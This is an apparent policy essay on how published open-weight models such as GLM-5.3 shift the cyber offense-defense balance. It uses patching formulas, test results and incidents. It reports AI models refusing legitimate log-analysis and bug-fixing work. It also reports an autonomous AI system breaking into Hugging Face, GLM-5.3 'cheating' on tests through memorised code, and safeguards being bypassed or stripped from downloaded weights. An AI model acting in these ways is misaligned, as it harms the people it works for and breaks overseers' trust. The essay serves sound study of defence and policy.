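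The May figures don't show how many flaws remained in August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, though the reporting dates give some idea. For the flaws Anthropic had reported by May 22, the 90 days ended by August 20, about a week before GLM-5.3's weights were due. But Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws, and for any it reported after May 30, the 90 days ended after the weights were due.

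Whether the buffer had run out by then depends on the capability. GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Anthropic's best model in Z.ai's own test of finding flaws but remained well behind it in exploiting them. On Epoch's combined hacking measure, GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months before August, which means early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Glasswing's partners may therefore have had more than the four months between the two announcements, at least against attacks that need Mythos-level skill.

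### From a fix to a protected computer

A fix protects only the people who install it. Suppose that every *h* months, owners update half of the computers that are still vulnerable. After a buffer of four months, the share still exposed is

share exposed = 2^(−4/*h*)

With *h* = 1, the share of computers that are vulnerable halves four times before the open model arrives, to about 6%. With *h* = 4 it halves once, to 50%, and with *h* = 12 it falls only to about 79%.

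The formula assumes that the fix exists on the first day. If writing it takes *d* months, owners have 4 − *d* months left to install it, and the share becomes 2^(−(4−*d*)/*h*). The table shows results for two values of *d*, Anthropic's two-week average and the full 90 days that maintainers usually get. The values of *h* are hypothetical.

| Time in which half the remaining computers get the update | Fix ready at once | Fix takes two weeks | Fix takes 90 days |
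|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 9% | 50% |
| 4 months | 50% | 55% | 84% |
| 12 months | 79% | 82% | 94% |

When the fix takes 90 days, half of the computers are left exposed even if their owners update quickly. A faster fix barely helps if owners are slow to install it. A government that wants to make better use of the delay should first find out whether its problem is slow fixes or slow updates, since paying volunteer maintainers speeds up fixes, while modernising hospital computers speeds up updates.

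Official deadlines hint at how quickly determined organisations can repair security flaws. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, usually gives federal agencies 14 days to repair a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, and in one case in 2026 it gave them three, according to a briefing by the security vendor Pixee (2026). These deadlines don't show how long repairs actually take, and most organisations outside government don't have them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect users who are slow to update.

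Those slow users are the main problem. If nine tenths of all computers have an *h* of two weeks and the remaining tenth an *h* of a year, about 8% of all computers are still exposed after four months, and 96% of those are in the slow tenth. If that tenth includes most of a country's hospitals and water companies, the low overall figure is a poor measure of the danger.

Fixing flaws can make things worse for people who do not update, because a published fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw. Working back from the fix to the flaw used to take rare expertise. Anthropic's security researchers found that models can now do much of this work, and Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could do it for some Firefox fixes before users had received the update. Leaving the flaws unfixed would be no safer for long, because attackers with a similar model could find them. But a programme that produces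 thousands of fixes also has to get them installed, or it will expose the slowest users to attacks sooner.

Critics of open release doubt that the organisations most at risk can make use of a few months. Papadatos, one of these critics, notes in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware crew does. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* is much more hopeful, promising "light at the end of the tunnel" to teams that put everything else aside for security work. Mozilla's own results make that credible for a company with skilled engineers and control over its product. A hospital has neither and cannot suspend patient care, so Papadatos's objection still holds for places like hospitals, where a successful attack would do some of the worst harm.

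A hospital can still prepare in ways that do not depend on any particular fix. Anthropic recommends requiring a second proof of identity at login, tightening default network settings and keeping detailed logs. These measures are old and fairly cheap, and they also help against flaws that nobody has found yet. A count of fixed flaws leaves them out, so it may understate how much organisations did with the delay, though it is hard to know how many adopted them because of the warnings in April.

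### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and held back the weights for about two weeks. The company said it would use the time to test and strengthen the model's safety and security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Customers could already use the model through Z.ai's own service, but KrASIA reported that at first only selected security partners and verified users could use its most sensitive hacking functions.

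Z.ai also offered to scan open-source maintainers' code for bugs. By its own count, its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. These reports are useful, but they add work for the same kind of overstretched maintainers who had asked Anthropic to slow down.

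Two weeks is very little time for this work. In the formula above, an extra half month reduces the number of exposed computers by 29% if *h* is one month, by 8% if it is four and by 3% if it is twelve. These reductions apply only to flaws that already have a fix. If a partner discovers a serious flaw on the first day, the fix takes about two weeks on Anthropic's optimistic average, so hardly anyone would have installed it before the weights came out.

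The work on safety controls mainly helps Z.ai's own service and careless users, since Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the published weights. Most of the delay's benefit against deliberate misuse of the downloaded model must come from the partners' repairs and the test results, and the tests protect the public only if a bad enough result would have stopped the release.

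*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this temporary arrangement with the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. The American approach keeps control for longer, but it gives a company no control over models that competitors publish. Z.ai has at least shown that an open-weight developer can hold back a finished model and let defenders use it first. It could technically have waited four months, although rivals would have used that time to win its customers.

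### Who gets the head start

The delay helps those with access to the closed model. In Glasswing's first weeks, they were mainly large companies, most of them American, and Anthropic planned to expand the programme with "US and allied governments". A bank in New York could search its systems for vulnerabilities with the best tool available while a bank in Lagos waited for access.

The main defence of this arrangement is that many organisations depend on the same software. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. Once the library's developers fixed it, every maker of a device that uses wolfSSL could pass on the fix, including makers that had never heard of Glasswing. This benefit doesn't extend to software that only one organisation uses, or to old devices whose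 makers no longer send out updates. Both are common in places with little money for security.

Defenders can also lose access to a closed model. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government blocked foreign access to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best publicly available model, and Anthropic suspended it worldwide. Defenders who had built their work around Fable 5 lost it through a decision they had no part in. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) published on June 16, was weaker, but anyone could download it and no government could switch it off.

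A block on foreigners excludes most of the world's defenders and does nothing about open models that are already out. Supporters of strict controls can reply that attackers lost Fable 5 too, and that the suspension may even have slowed competitors if they learn from the outputs of closed models. But if governments want to use the delay before open models catch up, they need a way to preserve access for trusted defenders abroad when they restrict everyone else.

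Tom Uren, writing in Lawfare that June, called trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to concentrate on better security. He is right that such models can't be kept from bad actors permanently, as Toner also argues. But a delay of a few months would still help, because the better security he wants takes time to build.

The head start also depends on what other leading labs release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and withheld it. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5 is on par with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that sceptics cite its uneventful launch as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without such models. If the sceptics are right,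 the head start matters less than Anthropic claimed. But OpenAI could monitor and block GPT-5.5's users, so its quiet launch is only weak evidence about what would happen if anyone could download an equally strong model.

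## What defenders gain from models they can run themselves

When the head start ends, attackers and defenders can download the same model. Many supporters of open release expect defenders to have the advantage even then. An attacker can exploit a flaw only until somebody repairs it, and one repair protects every user who installs it. A program's owners can also search its code for flaws before they publish it. If developers remove flaws faster than they add them, attackers may eventually have few left to find.

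### When both sides search harder

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of its examples is the search for zero-days, software flaws that an attacker has found and the defenders have not. The paper treats everyone who wants to repair the software as a single defender.

Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker puts in effort *A* and the defenders put in effort *D*, measured so that one unit finds one flaw on average. As long as neither effort exceeds *N*, the attacker can expect

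zero-days = *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

The fraction is the share of flaws the defenders have missed. The table shows the result for a program with 100 flaws when both sides make the same effort.

| Effort on each side | Share the defenders have missed | Zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 99 | 1% | 1 |

More searching by both sides helps the attacker up to the halfway point and the defenders after it. At low effort, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so the defenders' work does little to hinder the attacker. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that this was the normal situation. At high effort, the defenders have found nearly all the flaws, probably including any that the attacker finds.

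The formula also gives the effort an attacker needs to find one zero-day on average. If the defenders raise their own effort from 90 units to 99, the attacker's rises tenfold, from 10 units to 100.

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a better tool for finding software flaws as extra effort by both attackers and defenders. Publishing a capable model similarly multiplies effort, but only for people who use it. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect of such tools ambiguous. They expect defenders to benefit in the long run, provided the tools become good enough to find a large majority of flaws and do so faster than programmers add new ones.

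This pattern doesn't hold in every conflict. If two navies both double their missiles, the attacker gains, because some defensive missiles always miss and the defender can't fill the whole sky with them. The hope for software depends on flaws being finite in number and repairs being permanent. Neither condition holds for phishing, where the weakness is a person's judgement. Garfinkel and Dafoe left that case for later work.

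Their formula assumes that each side's findings are independent of the other's. That may be nearly true of two people searching by hand, but two people running the same model will tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this overlap favours defenders, who only need to remove the flaws the attacker would have found. This is one of the better arguments for open weights in particular, because a defender can rehearse an attack with the same model the attacker will use. But the overlap is never complete, because an attacker can adapt the model or run it for longer.

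Supporters also point to open-source software, where publishing the code has usually helped defenders more than attackers. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) tests that comparison using conditions from earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe. Publication makes less difference to attackers or defenders who would probably have obtained the same thing anyway, and it helps defenders less when solutions are hard to spread. The paper tentatively concludes that publishing AI models helps attackers more, relative to defenders, than publishing software does. Part of the reason may be that people who find a flaw in a program's published code can fix it for everyone, whereas people who use a downloaded model to find flaws in thousands of other programs depend on each program's owner to fix them.

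### A program with 100 flaws

A second calculation shows how thorough the defenders have to be. A program again has 100 flaws. Before the attacker starts, the defenders find and fix each flaw with probability *p*, so that on average a share *p* is gone. The attacker then finds each remaining flaw with probability *q*. The chance that a given flaw is still there and that the attacker finds it is *q*(1 − *p*), so the chance that the attacker finds at least one is

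1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *p*))^100

The last few flaws matter so much because the attacker needs only one. If *q* is 5% and the defenders fix 90% of the flaws, the attacker has a 39% chance of success. If they fix 99%, that chance drops to 5%.

But a better model also raises *q*. If *q* rises to 50%, the attacker's chance is 39% again, even though only one flaw is left on average. To bring that chance back to 5%, defenders would have to fix 99.9% of the flaws. The chance depends only on the product of *q* and the share of flaws left unfixed, so if attackers become ten times better at finding flaws, defenders have to cut the number remaining to a tenth to keep the chance the same.

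An open release raises *q* for every program at once, but raises *p* only for programs that somebody scans and repairs. With *p* at zero and *q* at 5%, the attacker succeeds 99% of the time. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains why many programs could end up in this position. Large technology companies pay for the best defences, and some of the benefit reaches their customers. But those customers often also run homegrown software, such as a hospital's own booking system, which nobody else will search for flaws.

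The calculation leaves out several things, and most of them hurt the defenders. It counts a flaw as gone once a fix exists, but slow installation can leave most computers exposed for months. It also leaves out attackers who get in with a stolen password and need no flaw. Finally, it treats the flaws as independent, although a defender who scans with the attacker's model does better than this assumption implies. If a model always finds the same 30 of 100 flaws, a defender who runs it first and fixes those 30 leaves nothing for an attacker with the same model. With *p* and *q* both at 30%, the formula would make a successful attack practically certain.

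New code is probably the largest omission. Suppose the defenders have removed all but one of the program's flaws, but its developers publish a new version every month, and each version adds one flaw that the scan misses. After a year there are 13 flaws. If later scans don't catch them, an attacker with a *q* of 5% succeeds almost half the time instead of 5% of the time. Defenders therefore have to keep searching, which favours organisations that can afford to build scanning into their daily work.

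The stock of flaws in the Linux kernel, a program of more than 40 million lines, shows little sign of shrinking so far. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* reports that people found about 500 flaws per version around kernel 6.9, about 1,200 for version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for 7.2. Risky Bulletin's *Linux kernel discloses 442 CVEs as AI bugpocalypse settles in* reports that the project once disclosed 442 flaws in three days, probably found by AI tools, though nobody has confirmed this. Rising counts are consistent with the theory, since one would expect them early on, when the searchers have become much better and most of the old flaws are still there. If the stock is finite and repairs outpace new mistakes, the counts should eventually fall, which would be the first good evidence that Linux has passed the halfway point.

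Defenders could estimate the total number of flaws from how many two teams both find, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from how often they catch the same fish twice. If one team finds 60 flaws, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists, the total is roughly 60 × 50/30 = 100. But two teams that use the same model will find many of the same flaws whatever the total is, so their estimate would be far too low and they might stop searching too early.

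### Hugging Face's investigation

The theory is about finding flaws, but defenders also have to work out what an intruder has done. In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into the hosting platform Hugging Face and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to use leading closed models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

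The staff then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They say this took hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

Fortune (2026) later reported that the models that had refused much of the work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that a combination of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had carried out the attack. So the attack came from closed models run by their own developer, and an open model helped to investigate it.

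Hugging Face's disclosure describes using GLM-5.2 only to analyse the attack after it was detected, although Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, writes that the company used it for the detection itself. The company's monitoring system, which also uses language models, had already raised the alarm, and the company does not say which models those were. The open model therefore helped by speeding up the investigation. That matters a lot while an intruder may still be inside, though nobody can say how much damage the saved days prevented.

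Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders in the middle of an attack can't have tools that refuse to look at malicious code or flag their account. His company's business depends on open models, and he has opposed restrictions on them before. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hugging Face's own conclusion was milder. It wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it advised defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own infrastructure before an incident.

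The refusals seem to have been mistakes by Anthropic's own standards. Its account of Fable 5's safeguards lists log analysis, incident response and the study of malicious software as benign uses that the filters are not meant to block. But Anthropic deliberately gave the filters a safety margin, which blocks some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it widened that margin for Fable 5. A request full of real attack commands is the sort the margin would catch. Anthropic could narrow the margin or remove it for verified security teams without publishing any weights.

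People who repair software have similar complaints. One developer claimed that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that this is one user's report, not a measured result. Anthropic also lists fixing known flaws as benign, so the report, if accurate, is another case of filters blocking work they were supposed to allow.

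### Bugs found with open models

Z.ai says its models have found 2,400 flaws, the largest reported result for open models in defence, but Axios reported the figure without saying how many the programs' maintainers had confirmed or fixed. In Anthropic's scan of open-source projects, reviewers confirmed 62% of the supposedly serious flaws they checked. If Z.ai's findings held up equally well, about 620 of its 1,000 supposedly serious flaws would be real, and finding them would make users safer only if they were then fixed.

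Checking the flaws that a model reports takes work. The researchers who built CyberGym, a test of how well models find software flaws, also ran a search for unknown ones. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the search produced 759 crashes in 60 projects, of which 35 still occurred in the latest versions. Checks by hand then left nine new flaws, about one for every 84 crashes. That ratio may exaggerate the human work, since software can rerun the crashes on the latest version, which would leave about four checks per flaw. Even four checks would be noticeable work for a volunteer with one free evening a week. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) warns of the same problem in monitoring, where false alarms can overwhelm the people who respond to them.

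An attacker bears less of this cost, because the attacker can stop after one real flaw while the defenders have to keep going.

Independent tests confirm that open models have become useful for this work, though perhaps less so than their developers' figures suggest. Z.ai reported a CyberGym score of 84.5% for GLM-5.3. According to noze, the test's public ranking did not include that score on August 18, 2026, but listed Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.1 at 68.7% and GLM-4.7 at 23.5%. The same model can do five times better when given more information about the flaw, noze adds, so scores mean little unless the conditions match. A company scanning its own code for unknown flaws cannot give the model a description of them.

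CAISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind closed models in hacking, but the gap it found in software engineering may matter more for defence. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on an engineering test that CAISI wrote itself, so no model could have seen the answers in training. Attackers need a model that finds flaws, but defenders also need one that repairs them without breaking anything else. If open models are weaker at engineering than at hacking, publishing them helps attackers sooner than defenders. However, one test is weak evidence that they are, and a team can find flaws with an open model and write the repairs with a closed one.

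Low price is the clearest attraction. Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the web-hosting company Vercel, said that his engineers had tried using GLM-5.3 to find bugs in websites, and he expected its low cost to be a boon for defenders (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, 2026). The same source reports that Z.ai launched a scanning service called OpenVuln with the model. A small software company could use that service without owning special hardware, but it would have to send its code to Z.ai.

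### The July letter and the defenders left outside

The letter of July 24, 2026 made the defence argument to Washington. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising it and reads it as an attempt to stop the US government from limiting open models on safety grounds. Google and OpenAI joined the 25 original signatories over the first weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By August 3, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the page that carries the letter, counted more than 270 companies and organisations, which did not include Anthropic.

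Many of the signatories would profit from what they ask for. Nvidia would sell more chips, and The State of AI adds that Microsoft hosts open models as well as selling closed ones. Cheaper models would presumably lower the cost of products from security companies that signed, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain by sales, since it mostly sells closed models. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation are non-profits that look after software attackers would like to break. None of this settles whether the argument is right, but the number of signatures is weak evidence for it.

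The signatories argue that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, but concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Their premise about defenders is sound, and companies on both sides of the dispute accept something like it. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that in late August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". But the premise implies only that defenders need access to capable models. Publishing weights, which the signatories go on to defend, is one way to provide that access, and the only one that gives attackers the same access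 on the same terms.

Shortly after GLM-5.2 came out, Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that policy favored attackers over defenders. When attackers used a closed model, the provider kept records that could later expose their methods and targets. GLM-5.2 removed that risk for anyone with eight high-end Nvidia chips. Meanwhile, defenders had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos, which ran on private servers monitored by teams dedicated to catching misuse.

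Saxe wants governments to help defenders adopt AI faster instead of concentrating on keeping attackers away from the best models, even if some attackers then get into closed models too. He would start with security departments and the companies that supply them, because he thinks few products yet make good use of what the models can do. He also says that defenders had fixed the bugs found by frontier models far faster than attackers had exploited new ones. That may be true of well-staffed companies, but volunteers had repaired only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic reported to them. A lack of known attacks is also weak evidence about attackers who have just gained the ability to work unseen.

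People who favour open weights can accept much of what Saxe says, but he argues for wide access to closed models as the remedy for the emergency that a capable open model would pose.

### Wide access without published weights

The main alternative to publication is a trusted-access scheme, in which a developer gives vetted users a closed model with fewer restrictions. Project Glasswing is one example, and Z.ai ran another in the weeks before it published GLM-5.3. The table compares the usual features of such schemes with those of an ordinary closed service and an open-weight model.

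| | Ordinary closed service | Trusted access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | most paying customers | organisations the developer has vetted | anyone, including attackers |
| Refusals | frequent in security work | fewer | none, once someone removes them |
| Cost | a fee for each use | a fee for each use | a free download, plus machines and staff |
| Privacy | data goes to the provider | data goes to the provider | data can stay in the building |
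| Dependence | provider or government can end access | provider or government can end access | nobody can withdraw a copy |
| Who can notice misuse | the provider | the provider | nobody outside |

The weakness of trusted access is that defenders must be vetted before they can use the model. A developer can vet a few hundred organisations with some care, and it will naturally start with large ones it knows. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that advanced defensive tools should also reach smaller security teams and open-source software developers. Vetting also takes time, and a company that discovers an intruder can't wait for an answer to its application, so it would have to join beforehand.

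Refusals are easier to solve, because with reliable vetting a closed model could do nearly everything for a defender that a model with its safeguards removed can. Anthropic currently blocks Fable 5 from authorised break-in tests and from writing working attacks for security assessments, both ordinary work for security professionals. It expects to keep doing so until it can better limit these functions to people it can trust.

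Under one of Anthropic's rules, the company tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but considers it beneficial to let Fable 5 find and fix flaws that many models can find. Each stronger open model therefore gives Anthropic a reason to let ordinary customers do more with Fable 5. Defenders who never download a model may benefit from an open release as a result, but only after attackers have the same ability.

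Whether an open model saves a defender money depends on how much the defender uses it. Suppose a closed service charges 15 dollars for a scan, and a machine that can run a large open model rents for 15,000 dollars a month. A company that scans more than 1,000 times a month saves money with the open model. A company that scans 50 times a month would pay 750 dollars for the closed service and 15,000 dollars for the machine. Several small companies could share a machine or use a hosting firm, but they would then be sending their data outside the company again.

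Models that defenders run themselves offer privacy and independence that a closed service can't fully match. An investigator may be unable to send stolen passwords or patient records to another company, whatever that company promises. A closed service can also become unavailable. Fable 5 was suspended in June, and although Anthropic has since restored it, a security team that relied on it had no way to know how long the suspension would last.

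To estimate how much these differences matter, we can apply the formula above to 1,000 hypothetical programs with 100 flaws each. We assume that a program loses 99% of its flaws if its owner scans it with a capable model, and 90% otherwise. An attacker has a 20% chance of finding each remaining flaw with such a model and a 5% chance without one. The vetted scheme reaches 300 owners, and a closed service with good admission for defenders reaches 800. The table shows the number of programs in which an attacker finds at least one flaw.

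| Owners who scan with a capable model | Attackers lack such a model | Attackers have one |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 291 programs | 662 programs |
| 800 | 118 programs | 319 programs |

Publishing the weights lets more owners scan their programs, but it also gives attackers the model, so the right-hand column applies. If 800 owners use the published model, attackers get into 319 programs, slightly more than the 291 under the narrow vetted scheme. If all 1,000 owners use it, attackers get into 181, still more than the 118 under a broad closed service. In this example, publication can beat the narrow vetted scheme if enough owners use the model, but it never beats a broad closed service that attackers can't use.

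Once attackers have a comparable open model from somebody else, keeping a similar model closed no longer protects anyone, and the outcome depends on how many owners scan their programs. A narrow access scheme then leaves 662 programs open to attack, more than twice as many as wide access of either kind. Saxe's argument and the letter's are strongest in this situation. The figures are invented, and the gap between the columns would be smaller if attackers could misuse the closed service without the provider noticing.

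De Gregorio suggests a compromise in which a developer publishes most of a model and keeps the parts most useful for attacks behind a licence or an identity check. He admits this is technically difficult. It would also fail if people could retrain the published part to recover what is missing.

A security team can already use a closed model for most of its work and keep an open one on its own machines for sensitive data and for times when the closed model refuses a request or suddenly becomes unavailable. GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face's investigation, and it will remain available whether or not anyone publishes a stronger model, so the need for a private backup is a weak reason to release one. The developer of a stronger model would have to show that it does something for defenders that existing open models can't, such as finding flaws those models miss, and attackers would get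 that ability on the same day.

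## What attackers gain from the same models

The best evidence of what a strong open model does for attackers comes from GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in August 2026. By the end of October, Anthropic, CAISI, the AI security firm Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute had tested its hacking ability. All four worked in laboratories, so they measured what the model can do rather than what criminals and states have done with it.

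### Four tests of GLM-5.3

Three of the four used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the official fix, then has to write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to gain control over the program. Each flaw is worth up to 16 points, with full marks for an exploit that can run any code the attacker chooses.

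Anthropic gave GLM-5.3 ten attempts at each flaw, 410 in total. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that 50 of them produced a complete exploit, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. On 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Two other open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

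Anthropic's researchers also worked with the model directly, which is closer to how a skilled attacker would use it. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page. The researcher gave it less than an hour of attention over a day. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash started from public information about two known flaws and produced a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and at a cost of $20.40. The researchers are specialists who know where to point a model and can recognise a promising lead. A novice might get much less, and a single success does not show how often such sessions fail.

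CAISI combines several hacking tests into one score. In September, it concluded that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking and about four months behind the American frontier. On ExploitBench, CAISI gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 points, counting the best of three tries. In July, it had measured the equivalent of 3.4 points for GLM-5.2 and 9.2 for Mythos Preview. The extra tries may explain GLM-5.3's small lead over Mythos Preview, but they are unlikely to explain why it scored nearly three times as high as GLM-5.2.

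According to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026), Japan's institute allowed one try per flaw and at first got the opposite result. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points and GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80. The testers then found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings in the software that connects the model to the test, mainly so that the model kept its earlier reasoning. After that, GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37.

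With the new settings, GLM-5.3 reached the top level on eight flaws, while GLM-5.2 reached it on none. Claude Opus 4.8 reached it on one and averaged 5.22, but the institute had apparently tested Opus before changing the settings, so the comparison may overstate GLM-5.3's advantage. The full run cost an estimated $679, or about $85 for each top-level exploit.

The failed first run shows that a low test score can understate what a model can do. Changing three settings raised the score almost fourteenfold, and an attacker with a downloaded model can try different settings for months. Four weeks earlier, the same institute had tested GLM-5.2 and reported that the spread of advanced exploit-writing to open models was limited.

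Irregular ran tests closer to a whole attack, using 13 scenarios that draw on real incidents and require a model to get through several dependent stages in a simulated network. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Leading closed models did far better in separate assessments, completing 9 of 10 scenarios in one and 12 of 12 in another, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved the 9 of 10 result, and The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* notes that the tests were not identical.

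GLM-5.3 therefore seems closer to the best closed models at writing exploits than at carrying an attack through a network.

### From a test to a defended network

An attacker needs more than a V8 exploit to take control of a computer. Japan's institute points out that the test runs V8 alone, while a real browser has further protections, such as a sandbox that confines the code it runs. The flaws are also public, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included analyses of them, or even finished exploits.

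Irregular found evidence of this kind of memory in a separate test, in which GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. The model had used code it remembered in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Remembering the original code helps a model spot what the testers changed, but it should help less against a flaw that was already in the original. Anthropic's session with the browser is better evidence of discovery, since the flaws there were new.

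UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on their simulated corporate network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while GLM-5.2 got to step 11 on average. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it a way in. But they also note that their network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that its designers put in a path for the attacker to find.

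Adding the missing alarms can greatly change the result. Suppose a criminal group attacks 1,000 companies with a model that, like Kimi K3, finishes one attack in ten when nobody is watching. If each step has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that makes the defenders throw the attacker out, the probability of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed is 0.95³², or 19%. The chances in the table are hypothetical.

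| Chance that a step gives the attacker away | Attacks that stay unnoticed to the end | Companies lost out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100 |
| 1% | 72% | 72 |
| 5% | 19% | 19 |
| 10% | 3% | 3 |

Even modest monitoring stops most of these attacks if somebody responds to the alarm. The first row of the table covers companies without monitoring, where the laboratory result applies almost directly. "At least once" is a sufficient measure of success for a gang that doesn't care whom it robs, but a weak one for a spy who wants to get into one particular ministry and can't risk nine failures.

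### The dispute over Anthropic's report

Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. Their employer, Anthropic, has a commercial interest in that conclusion. It sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's much cheaper ones, and Tom's Hardware notes that the company is considering a stock market listing. Anthropic also wants governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, which could slow Z.ai down. But it gains no customers by announcing that a cheap competitor nearly matches its own Mythos Preview.

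The other tests mostly support the claim about capability. Japan's institute, which sells no models, also found that GLM-5.3 was much better at writing exploits than GLM-5.2, and Anthropic says its findings broadly match CAISI's. Irregular's results suggest that the resemblance to the best closed models does not extend to whole attacks. None of the four tests measured how many more people would be attacked as a result.

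The claim about safeguards is weaker. Anthropic used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's protections in 64% to 100% of its simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. But the other evaluations suggest that attackers often don't need to bypass anything. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests but complied with all ten exploit-writing tasks, which had no stated criminal purpose.

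Stronger refusals would not have lasted either. Kumari reports that within days, several developers published copies of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed. When Anthropic made its own copy, the refusal rate on two sets of harmful requests fell from over 90% to 2% or 3%, and the model's general scientific ability stayed about the same. Attackers' added capability therefore comes mainly from the publication of such a strong model's weights, and the quality of its refusals made little difference. Anthropic asks developers to put safeguards around such models, but most safeguards stop working once the weights are public.

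Z.ai's account of its precautions has the same gap. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that the company described several layers of protection at launch: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights. The company did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's findings.

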